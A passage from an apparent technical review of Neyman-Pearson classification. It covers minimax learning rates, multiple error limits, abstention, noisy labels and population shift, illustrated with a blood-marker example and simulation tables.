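A class with a VC dimension of 3 or more always passes, because it can label some three points in every possible way. A class with a VC dimension of 1 or 2 may pass or fail. In the fourth row, a cut-off above 1 flags a region inside the one flagged by the extra rule, while a cut-off of 1 or less and the extra rule together cover the whole half-line. Kalan and Kpotufe's *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) had already proved a worst-case lower bound for classes with a VC dimension of at least 3, in a setting where the learner may also use data from a population similar to class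 1.

The likelihood ratio rules for a given pair of distributions also fail the test, because lowering the threshold only adds to the flagged region, however complicated that region is.

### The rates when class 0 is known

Suppose first that the learner knows the distribution of class 0 and has a sample only from class 1. Kalan and Kpotufe think this a fair approximation when class 0 data are abundant. It also isolates the difficulty that comes from not knowing class 1. The learner can calculate R0 for every rule, and must always return an admissible one, meaning a rule with R0 ≤ α. For limits below 1/2 and finite V, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their theorem gives these rates:

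- If the class separates three points, there is a class 0 distribution for which the minimax rate is √(V/n1).
- If it does not, and the admissible rules have no largest member, the rate is V/n1.
- If it does not, and the admissible rules have a largest member, the excess is zero.

The largest member is an admissible rule that flags everything any other admissible rule flags. Classes that don't separate three points have a VC dimension of at most 2, so for them V/n1 is the same as 1/n1 up to a constant factor.

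The slow rate applies to some class 0 distributions but not necessarily all. Suppose a marker can't be negative and is exactly 0 in 10% of class 0. Any rule of the form "flag x ≤ c" that flags anything then has a type I error of at least 10%, so none is admissible at a limit of 5%. With only the upper cut-offs left, the two-sided class of rules behaves like a one-sided one.

### Comparing two regions

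To prove the slow rate for small V, Kalan and Kpotufe place a share α of class 0 at the point x1, another share α at x2, and the rest at x0. An admissible rule can flag x1 or x2 but not both. Class 1 lies entirely on x1 and x2, with slightly more on one of them, and the learner has to find out which.

If class 1 is split 52% to 48%, the wrong choice lowers detection by 4 percentage points. With 100 class 1 cases, the sample majority favors the wrong choice about 34% of the time. This falls to 16% with 625 cases (1/0.04²) and to about 2% with 2,500. But for any sample size, some gaps are small enough that the learner will often choose wrongly. The average excess type II error is largest when the gap is about 0.75/√n1, where n1 is the number of class 1 cases. The learner then chooses wrongly 23% of the time, so the average excess is about 0.17/√n1.

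Randomizing between x1 and x2 doesn't help. A classifier that flags each of them half the time always has an excess type II error of half the gap. Randomization removes jumps in the trade-off curve, but it doesn't provide the missing information about class 1.

For larger V, the proof uses many such choices at once. A linear classifier on 100 measurements has a VC dimension of 101, so the proof can use 50 pairs of points and one further point, x0. Each of the 100 paired points holds a share α/50 of class 0, so an admissible rule can flag at most 50 of them. In each pair, one point is slightly more likely than the other under class 1. With 10,000 class 1 cases, only about 200 fall in each pair, and the worst-case excess is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for a single pair.

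### Nested rules

If the class does not separate three points, the regions flagged by the admissible rules are nested. Any two of these rules together flag at most a fraction 2α of class 0, which is less than 1, so they leave some point unflagged. If neither region contained the other, each rule would also flag a point that the other does not, and the class would separate these three points.

Flagging more cases never raises the type II error, so if there is a largest admissible rule, the learner can return it without looking at any class 1 data. For one-sided thresholds on the blood marker with α = 0.05, this rule is the cut-off at 1.645. It is still the best admissible threshold even if class 1 lies mostly below zero, although it would then detect very little.

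The umbrella algorithm relies on the same structure. Once training has produced a score, its cut-offs are nested, so choosing one requires only class 0 cases, though class 1 data matter for training the score.

Kalan and Kpotufe give an example without a largest rule. Half of class 0 follows the standard normal distribution and the other half has a single value, z. If z is 1.282, which a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time, and the limit is 0.05, the rule "flag x ≥ 1.282" has a type I error of 0.55 because it flags everything at z. Every cut-off above 1.282 has a type I error below 0.05 and is therefore admissible, but none is the lowest because there is always another closer to 1.282.

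Class 1 may have cases just above 1.282, so the learner needs data to decide how close to 1.282 to set the cut-off. It can use the lowest class 1 value in the sample that exceeds 1.282. For the learner to miss a new class 1 case that another admissible rule would catch, the case must then lie above 1.282 and below all the sample values in that range. The new case and the n1 class 1 cases in the sample are all equally likely to be the lowest above 1.282, so the probability of such a miss is at most 1/(n1 + 1).

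The rate is so much faster because, when one region contains another, a single class 1 case that falls only in the larger one shows that it detects more, so the learner doesn't have to compare two frequencies. If 1% of class 1 lies in the extra part, a few hundred class 1 cases will almost certainly include one from it.

No learner can improve on the 1/n1 rate here by more than a constant factor. Suppose 99% of class 1 has the value 5. In about 37% of samples of 100 class 1 cases, every case is a 5, and the learner then picks some cut-off above 1.282. If the other 1% of class 1 lies between 1.282 and that cut-off, the learner misses all of it.

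The table compares the worst-case average excess in these examples, in percentage points.

| Class 1 cases | Three points, two regions to compare | Nested rules, no largest | Nested rules with a largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | at most 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | at most 0.10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | at most 0.01 | 0 |

The case without a largest rule is something of a technicality. If the rules flag values strictly above the cut-off, "flag x > 1.282" is admissible in the example, with a type I error of exactly 0.05. Rules of this form always have a largest admissible member, whatever the distribution of class 0. One-sided thresholds on counts also have one, as does any finite set of nested rules, such as those whose cut-offs a computer can store.

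Kalan and Kpotufe's upper bounds contain an extra factor of log n1 inside the rates, and they expect this gap to be hard to close. When class 0 is known, the ranking argument avoids the factor for nested rules. The factor also seems unnecessary for other classes of rules. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) notes that ERM attains the rate without a logarithm in ordinary classification, and the uniform convergence behind that result also holds for the type II errors of the admissible rules.

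### When class 0 is also unknown

If the learner has only a sample from class 0, Kalan and Kpotufe require relaxed control, version (d), with slack ε0 and failure probability δ0, and they give the learner enough class 0 cases to achieve it. A rule that uses the slack may have a type II error below β(α), so they count a negative excess as zero.

The three-point population shows why this slack doesn't make the worst case easier. If α = 0.05, x1 and x2 each hold 5% of class 0. A rule that flags both has a type I error of 10%, which exceeds the limit even with a slack of one percentage point. The learner therefore still faces the same choice, and the lower bound of order √(V/n1) still holds.

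The theorem requires the slack to be at most α/V, so that it can't admit an extra point in the construction with many pairs. This is hard to meet for a rich class. For the linear classifier on 100 measurements and α = 0.05, the slack can be at most 0.0005, which would take hundreds of millions of class 0 cases. With a larger slack, the construction still works, but with fewer pairs. A slack of 0.005 allows nine pairs, and the worst-case excess with 10,000 class 1 cases is then about 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

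Cannon and colleagues' method attains the √(V/n1) rate up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term δ0 that accounts for samples in which the class 0 data are misleading. Its dependence on n1 is therefore close to the best possible for classes that separate three points.

For the remaining classes, the rate is still either V/n1 or zero, but not knowing the class 0 distribution can change which applies. With rules of the form "flag x ≥ c", a class 0 sample behaves like a set of point masses. Every cut-off just above a certain sample value meets the sample limit, but a cut-off exactly at that value does not. So no largest rule meets the limit, even for the normally distributed blood marker, and the worst-case rate rises from zero to 1/n1.

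For rules of the form "flag x > c", there is always a largest rule that meets the sample limit α + ε0/2, and the learner returns it. With probability at least 1 − δ0, this rule flags everything that the best rule at α flags and has a type I error of at most α + ε0. Its excess type II error is then zero, and the learner again needs no class 1 data.

In all these results, class 0 cases determine how small the slack can be and class 1 cases determine the excess type II error. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division for surrogate losses. There, the excess over the limit shrinks like 1/√n0 and the excess type II error like 1/√n1.

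### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility result

Rigollet and Tong's class contains two rules, one that never flags and one that flags [0, α]. The class is nested, so it doesn't separate three points. If the learner knows that class 0 is uniform on [0, 1], the interval rule is the largest admissible rule, and the theorem guarantees zero excess type II error and a type I error that never exceeds α. But a learner that must rely on class 0 data alone to stay within the limit can have an excess of 1 at every sample size.

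The difference is that only a learner that knows class 0 can calculate that the interval contains exactly a fraction α of that class. Knowing class 0 doesn't help in Rigollet and Tong's proposition, which requires a type I error strictly below α, whereas Kalan and Kpotufe's theorem allows the error to equal α.

The table shows what the best learner can achieve with the two rules when all of class 1 lies inside [0, α] and the interval holds exactly α of class 0.

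| Knowledge of class 0 | Required guarantee | Excess type II error |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | R0 ≤ α in every sample | 0 |
| Sample only | R0 ≤ α + ε0 with probability 1 − δ0 | 0 with probability at least 1 − δ0 |
| Sample only | R0 ≤ α with probability 1 − δ | 1 with probability at least 1 − δ |

The failure in the last row extends beyond this small class to any class of rules in which one rule flags x1 but not x0 and another flags neither. Suppose a share α of class 0 lies at x1 and the rest at x0, while all of class 1 lies at x1. The best rule flags x1 and misses none of class 1. But by the same argument as for the two rules, the learner must leave x1 unflagged with probability at least 1 − δ, and it then misses all of class 1.

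One-sided thresholds meet this condition, and so does every class that separates three points. The worst-case excess type II error therefore doesn't shrink for deterministic classifiers that must keep an exact limit using only a sample from class 0.

### Comparison with ordinary classification

In ordinary classification, which aims for the lowest overall error, the worst-case excess error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2) for any set of two or more different rules, including one-sided thresholds. Here n is the number of labelled cases. Suppose 20% of all cases lie between two cut-offs, and 52% of these belong to class 1. The lower cut-off then has an error rate 0.8 percentage points below that of the higher one. The learner has to discover this by counting labels, and it needs about 1,700 cases in that range to have a 95% chance of choosing the better cut-off.

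When class 0 is known, the Neyman-Pearson problem requires no such count. If the lower cut-off meets the limit, it is at least as good as the higher one, because false flags matter only when they exceed that limit.

Faster rates do occur in ordinary classification, but they depend on how the distribution interacts with the class of rules, for example on how noisy the labels are near the best boundary. The distribution can also speed up Neyman-Pearson learning, as under the margin conditions that Tong and Zhao and colleagues use. Kalan and Kpotufe add a source of fast rates that depends on the class of rules and holds for every distribution of class 1.

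Their slow rate likewise describes the worst case, and a particular problem can be far easier. Suppose a learner knows the blood marker's distribution in class 0 but not whether class 1 has higher or lower values. It has to choose between flagging values above 1.645 and flagging values below −1.645. If class 1 has mean 2 and variance 1, as before, 64% of it lies in the upper region and about 0.01% in the lower. After ten class 1 cases, the chance of choosing the wrong region is about 0.004%. The slow rate appears only when class 1 is split almost evenly between the two regions.

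Rahimi and colleagues point out that earlier work on constrained learning often states its results as if one sample size were enough for all distributions. Those results assume Slater's condition, which requires some classifier to meet every limit with a margin. That margin depends on the distributions, so the sample size needed does too. Kalan and Kpotufe require only that at least one classifier in the class meets the limit.

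## Several limits, abstention, wrong labels and changed populations

The guarantees so far assume that there is one limit, that the classifier must decide every case, that the labels are correct, and that future cases come from the same population as the data. In practice any of these assumptions can fail.

### Several limits

The never-flag rule always meets a single limit, but when two or more classes have limits, no classifier may be able to meet them all. Suppose a clinic uses the blood marker to sort patients into disease A, disease B and healthy, and wants to misclassify at most 5% of the patients with each disease. The marker has mean 0 in A and mean 2 in B, with variance 1 in both. A cut-off of 1.645 meets the limit for A but misclassifies 36% of patients with B, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no rule that meets the limit for A can misclassify fewer. Using the healthy label doesn't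 help, because it is an error for patients with either disease.

Tian and Feng, in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, give the exact condition for normal classes whose measurements are independent with variance 1. Some classifier keeps the limits α1 and α2 on two classes if and only if the distance between their means is at least

z(1 − α1) + z(1 − α2),

with z(p) defined as before, so that z(0.95) = 1.645. Two limits of 5% require a distance of 3.29, and the diseases are only 2 apart. Limits of 16% on each disease are feasible, but limits of 15% are not. A user who tightens 16% to 15% as a safety margin therefore ends up with a problem that has no solution.

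Tian and Feng minimise a weighted sum of the class errors Rk, with weights wk that add up to 1, subject to limits αk on some of the classes. They give each limited class a Lagrange multiplier λk and look at the lowest value, over all classifiers, of

Σ wk·Rk + Σ λk·(Rk − αk).

For given multipliers, the classifier that attains this value assigns each case to the class with the highest (wk + λk)·P(k | x)/πk, where πk is the class's share of the population and λk is 0 for classes without a limit. The same expression can show that the limits are incompatible. For a classifier that keeps every limit, the first sum is at most 1 and the second is at most 0, so the expression is at most 1. If its lowest value exceeds 1 for even one choice of multipliers, no classifier keeps every limit. In the clinic, the error rates on the two diseases add up to at least 31.7%, while their limits add up to 10%.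 With a multiplier of 5 on each disease, the expression is at least 5 × (0.317 − 0.10) = 1.085, so no classifier can keep both limits.

With real data, the algorithm estimates the class probabilities, then searches for the multipliers that make the lowest value as high as possible. If the result exceeds 1 by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible. Otherwise it returns the classifier for those multipliers. One version, NPMC-CX, uses all the data for both steps, and its search is a convex problem. The other, NPMC-ER, estimates the probabilities on half of the data and counts errors on the other half. It needs more data but works better with flexible models such as random forests.

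Both guarantees are asymptotic. If the problem is feasible, each limited error is at most αk plus an amount that vanishes as the sample grows. If it is infeasible, the probability of detecting this tends to 1. The theorems assume, among other things, that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones, that few cases lie near the decision boundaries, and that there is no duality gap. For the normal classes above, a gap appears only when the limits are on the border of feasibility. Even in a favourable case, the bound on the excess error shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

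In a simulation with three normally distributed classes, the two classes with error limits were again 2 apart, and their limits were 15% and 30%. The errors clustered around the limits, so some exceeded them. NPMC-CX sometimes wrongly reported that the problem was infeasible, including in 54 of 500 runs in one setting. With 100,000 training cases, the algorithms accurately predicted which pairs of limits were feasible.

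Tian and Feng also sorted 264,274 loans from the lender LendingClub into defaulted, late and fully paid, with error limits of 30% for defaulted loans and 50% for late ones. Ordinary logistic regression and random forests tended to classify every loan as fully paid, since 76% of them were. The new methods held both errors near their limits. Defaulted and late loans look so alike that classifiers trained on those two groups alone got nearly 30% wrong, so much lower limits appeared infeasible.

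### Leaving cases undecided

A classifier for the blood marker can keep both errors at 5% if it leaves some patients undecided and refers them for another test. Rava and Gang limit the errors among the cases that do get a decision. Say that a classifier clears a case when it assigns it to class 0. The selective type I error is then

P0(flag) / (P0(flag) + P0(clear)),

and the selective type II error is the matching share of wrong decisions in class 1. Without the denominators, a classifier could meet both limits simply by rarely deciding. The goal is to leave as few cases undecided as the two limits allow.

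When the distributions are known, the best rule has two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio. It flags cases above the upper one, clears cases below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided. If there are ties at a cut-off, it chooses between the options at random. For the blood marker with both limits at 5%, the rule clears values below 0.09 and flags values above 1.91. It clears 53.7% of class 0, flags 2.8% and leaves 43.5% undecided. In class 1, it flags 53.7%, clears 2.8% and leaves the same share undecided. With limits of 10%, it leaves 19.4% undecided.

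To learn the cut-offs from data, Rava and Gang proceed as follows:

1. Train a score on part of the data and hold out cases from both classes.
2. For each pair of cut-offs, count the decisions and the errors in each class among the held-out cases. A pair passes if both error counts are low enough for the number of decisions.
3. Combine the highest lower cut-off and the lowest upper cut-off among all passing pairs. If they cross, use a single cut-off and decide every case.

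The combined pair also passes, and it decides every case that any passing pair decides.

The method needs no correction for the number of pairs it searches, even though a search over so many could easily favour lucky ones. For each class, the proof uses the held-out scores to build one sequence of biased coin tosses, where each toss is an "error" with probability equal to the limit. Any pair that breaks the limit and decides m cases makes at least as many errors as the first m tosses contain. A bad pair can therefore pass only if the tosses contain unusually few errors at some point in the sequence. Rava and Gang calculate the probability of this exactly, and at δ = 0.05 they set the pass mark so that this probability is at most about 2.5% for each class.

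The method meets both limits at once in the sense of version (b), control in probability. This guarantee holds at every sample size, for any score and any distributions. With both limits at 5% and δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 72 held-out cases from each class before it can decide anything, while the umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 from class 0.

Rava and Gang compared their method with two forms of Learn-then-Test. One tests all candidate pairs and corrects for the number of tests with Holm's adjustment. The other tests the pairs in an order chosen using the training data and stops at the first failure. The table shows the average share of cases left undecided.

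| Data | Limit on both errors | Rava and Gang | Fixed order | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classes 2 apart | 10% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Two adjacent rings of points | 10% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Reoffending | 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Reoffending | 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
| Credit card default | 20% | 58.7% | 100% | 64.2% |
| Credit card default | 30% | 13.5% | 100% | 20.1% |

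The fixed order works well when the training data rank the pairs correctly, as with the normal classes. With the classes 3 apart, it left slightly fewer cases undecided than Rava and Gang's method, 1.4% against 1.7%. On the credit card data, the first pair in the order failed its test in all 1,000 splits, so the procedure never decided a case. Rava and Gang chose the model for those data after a preliminary comparison based on their own method, which may have favoured that method.

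The method is also more cautious than necessary. In the simulations it broke a limit in at most 0.54% of runs, although δ allowed 5%. For the normal classes 2 apart, it left more than twice as many cases undecided as the best rule, which left 19.4% undecided. But an earlier method by Ndaoud and colleagues, which only holds the sample errors to 10%, broke at least one limit in 36% to 77% of runs.

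If the score distributions are smooth and a small shift of the cut-offs can lower both errors, the extra share of undecided cases shrinks like √(log n/n), where n is the size of the smaller held-out class. Without the second condition, it may not shrink at all. Suppose both classes are uniform on [0, 1] and both limits are 50%. A single cut-off at 0.5 decides every case and meets both limits exactly. But the two selective errors of any rule that decides some cases add up to 1, so they can't both be strictly below 50%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method therefore leaves every case undecided, whatever the sample size. The same problem arises in the two-rule counterexample, but there it leads to missed cases instead of undecided ones.

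### Wrong labels

Class 1 cases mislabelled as class 0 push the threshold up. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, using the same two normal distributions as the blood marker. When 15% of the cases labelled class 0 are mislabelled, the cut-off that flags 5% of all cases with that label rises from 1.645 to 2.52, and most of the flagged cases really belong to class 1. The table shows the effect of other mislabelled shares, ignoring sampling noise.

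| Mislabelled share of "class 0" | Cut-off | True type I error | Class 1 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 62% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 15% | 2.52 | 0.6% | 30% |

The umbrella algorithm therefore still meets the limit here, but detects far less than it could. Meeting the limit depends on mislabelling being unrelated to the measurements within each class. Suppose doctors label every class 0 patient with a marker above 2 as class 1. The remaining class 0 sample lacks its highest values, and a cut-off that flags 5% of that sample has a true type I error of 7.2%.

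Yao and colleagues correct the threshold for the case where the assumption holds. Let m0 be the share of true class 0 cases among those labelled class 0, and m1 their share among those labelled class 1. The type I error measured on the noisy labels then exceeds the true one by

(1 − m0)/(m0 − m1) × (share of "class 1" flagged − share of "class 0" flagged),

where the quotation marks refer to the noisy labels. With m0 = 0.85 and m1 = 0.15, the right cut-off of 1.645 flags 13.8% of "class 0" and 55.0% of "class 1". The formula gives an excess of 8.8 percentage points, which leaves a true error of 5%. The corrected algorithm estimates this excess from the data and loosens the threshold to match. Its failure probability is at most δ plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows, so the control is in probability but only approximately at level δ.

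The user has to supply m0 and m1, or at least bounds that understate the mislabelling. Understating it makes the classifier too cautious, but overstating it pushes the type I error above the limit. If the user assumes that 15% of the labels in each group are wrong when only 5% are, the formula gives a true type I error of nearly 15% for the blood marker. Estimates of m0 and m1 are risky because they can overstate the mislabelling. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, even estimates centred on the true values did not provide high-probability control of the type I error.

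Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that estimating the rates from the noisy data requires further assumptions. In the blood marker example, the data would look exactly the same if every label were right and 15% of class 0 had high marker values. The correct cut-off would then be 2.52 instead of 1.645.

Zhang and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features of x. The blood marker satisfies this assumption, since its ratio is exp(2x − 2). That ratio grows without bound as x increases, but when 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the ratio between the labelled groups levels off at 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which makes the mislabelling detectable. The assumption does not restrict the distribution of class 0.

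Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each case truly belongs to each class and using these probabilities to update the class shares, the mislabelling rates and a weighted logistic regression. Once the estimates settle, it picks the threshold at which the estimated type I error equals α. The true type I error is then at most α plus an amount of order n^(−1/2), so it can exceed α, but the possible excess shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows.

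In one simulation with normal data, 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, and α and δ were both 0.05. The table gives averages over 500 runs.

| Method | Cases per labelled class | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm, noise ignored | 1,000 | 0.4% | 68.9% |
| Umbrella algorithm, corrected with known rates | 1,000 | 2.4% | 42.7% |
| Empirical likelihood | 1,000 | 5.2% | 27.7% |
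| Umbrella algorithm, noise ignored | 5,000 | 0.6% | 62.2% |
| Umbrella algorithm, corrected with known rates | 5,000 | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Empirical likelihood | 5,000 | 5.0% | 27.9% |

The empirical likelihood method misses fewer class 1 cases partly because it has no safety margin. When its average type I error is at the limit, roughly half of its classifiers probably exceed that limit. On data from t-distributions, which violate its assumption about the likelihood ratio, its average type I error was 6.3% with 1,000 cases per group and still 6.1% with 5,000.

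Zhang and colleagues also tested the corrected umbrella algorithm with bounds in place of the true rates, and found it about as cautious as an algorithm that ignores the noise. But the formulas they print for the bounds give m0 = 1 and m1 = 0 in these settings, which amounts to assuming no mislabelling, so the result shows little about how the correction performs with informative bounds.

They add that combining their estimates with the umbrella algorithm gives the same guarantee as Yao and colleagues' method, without prior knowledge of the rates. This claim is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' simulation, in which centred estimates failed. The algorithm's safety margin and the errors in the estimated rates both shrink like n^(−1/2), so more data would not make the errors negligible relative to the margin.

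The method extends to several classes by feeding its estimates into NPMC-CX. In a four-class simulation with 20,000 noisy training cases, its overall error was 8.6%, the same as NPMC-CX with clean labels, while ignoring the noise gave 51.2%. The printed settings of a three-class simulation can't be right. The two classes with error limits are 2 apart, and the limits are 10% and 15%. By Tian and Feng's condition, no classifier can meet both limits in that setting, yet the reported errors are almost exactly at the limits.

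### A changed population

If only the mix of classes changes, both error rates stay the same, so Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds. A change within class 0 is more serious. Suppose the blood marker has mean 0 in class 0 at the hospital that supplied the data, but mean 0.5 at the hospital that uses the test. The cut-off of 1.645 then has a type I error of 12.6% instead of 5%, and collecting more data at the first hospital doesn't help.

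Kalan and colleagues study a learner with many cases from an old population, the source, and some from the new one, the target. Both classes may differ between the two populations, and the learner doesn't know by how much. The method works with a convex surrogate loss and a convex class of scores:

1. On the target data, keep the scores whose type I error is within α plus a slack and whose type II error is close to the lowest attainable.
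2. On the source data, find the lowest type I limit, not below α, that at least one of these scores meets. Discard the scores that exceed it by more than a slack.
3. Among the rest, choose a score with a nearly minimal type II error on both populations. If there is none, choose the best one on the target data.

These are all surrogate errors measured on samples. Harmful source data can do only limited damage, because they affect only the choice among scores that already did well on the target data.

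With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the surrogate type I error on the target is at most α + 2ε0, where ε0 shrinks like 1/√n0 and n0 is the number of target class 0 cases. The surrogate is never below the true error, so the same bound holds for the true type I error. This is relaxed control, version (d). The excess surrogate type II error is at most a constant times 1/√n1, where n1 is the number of target class 1 cases. This is the same order as the bound without source data, so the protection against harmful source data (negative transfer) holds up to a constant factor.

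Useful source data improve both bounds. For example, if class 0 has mean 0.5 in the old population and mean 0 in the new one, any blood marker cut-off with a type I error of 5% on the old population has a type I error of 1.6% on the new. With the means reversed, a cut-off that meets the 5% limit on the old population can have a type I error of 12.6% on the new, and the old limit adds no protection beyond that from the target data.

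The theorem also assumes that some score in the class of scores has a surrogate type I error of at most α/8 on the target, that there are at least as many target cases from class 0 as from class 1, and that ε0 is at most 7α/16. The last condition is demanding for a method meant for scarce target data. With the hinge loss, scores between −1 and 1, α = 0.1 and an overall failure probability of 5%, it requires about 85,000 target cases from class 0, before allowing for the richness of the class of scores.

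The experiments used neural networks to detect heavy rain at one location (the target) with the help of data from another (the source), and set α to 0.1. They had only 40 target cases per class and 50 to 950 source cases per class. When the source was informative, the method kept the type I error close to the limit, whereas training on the target data alone exceeded it by more and missed more of class 1. When the source was uninformative, the method did about as well as training on the target data alone. These results are encouraging, but they come from ten trials per setting and lie far outside the range the theorem covers.

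A user who needs the exact limit can instead train a score on the old data and set its threshold with the umbrella algorithm on class 0 cases from the new population. This gives control in probability without slack, however misleading the old data are, because the guarantee holds for any score. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method needs only 29 new class 0 cases. With 40 new cases, the threshold still has to be the highest of their scores, so the average type I error is only 2.4%, well below the 10% limit. If the old data led to a poor score, the classifier will also detect few class 1 cases.
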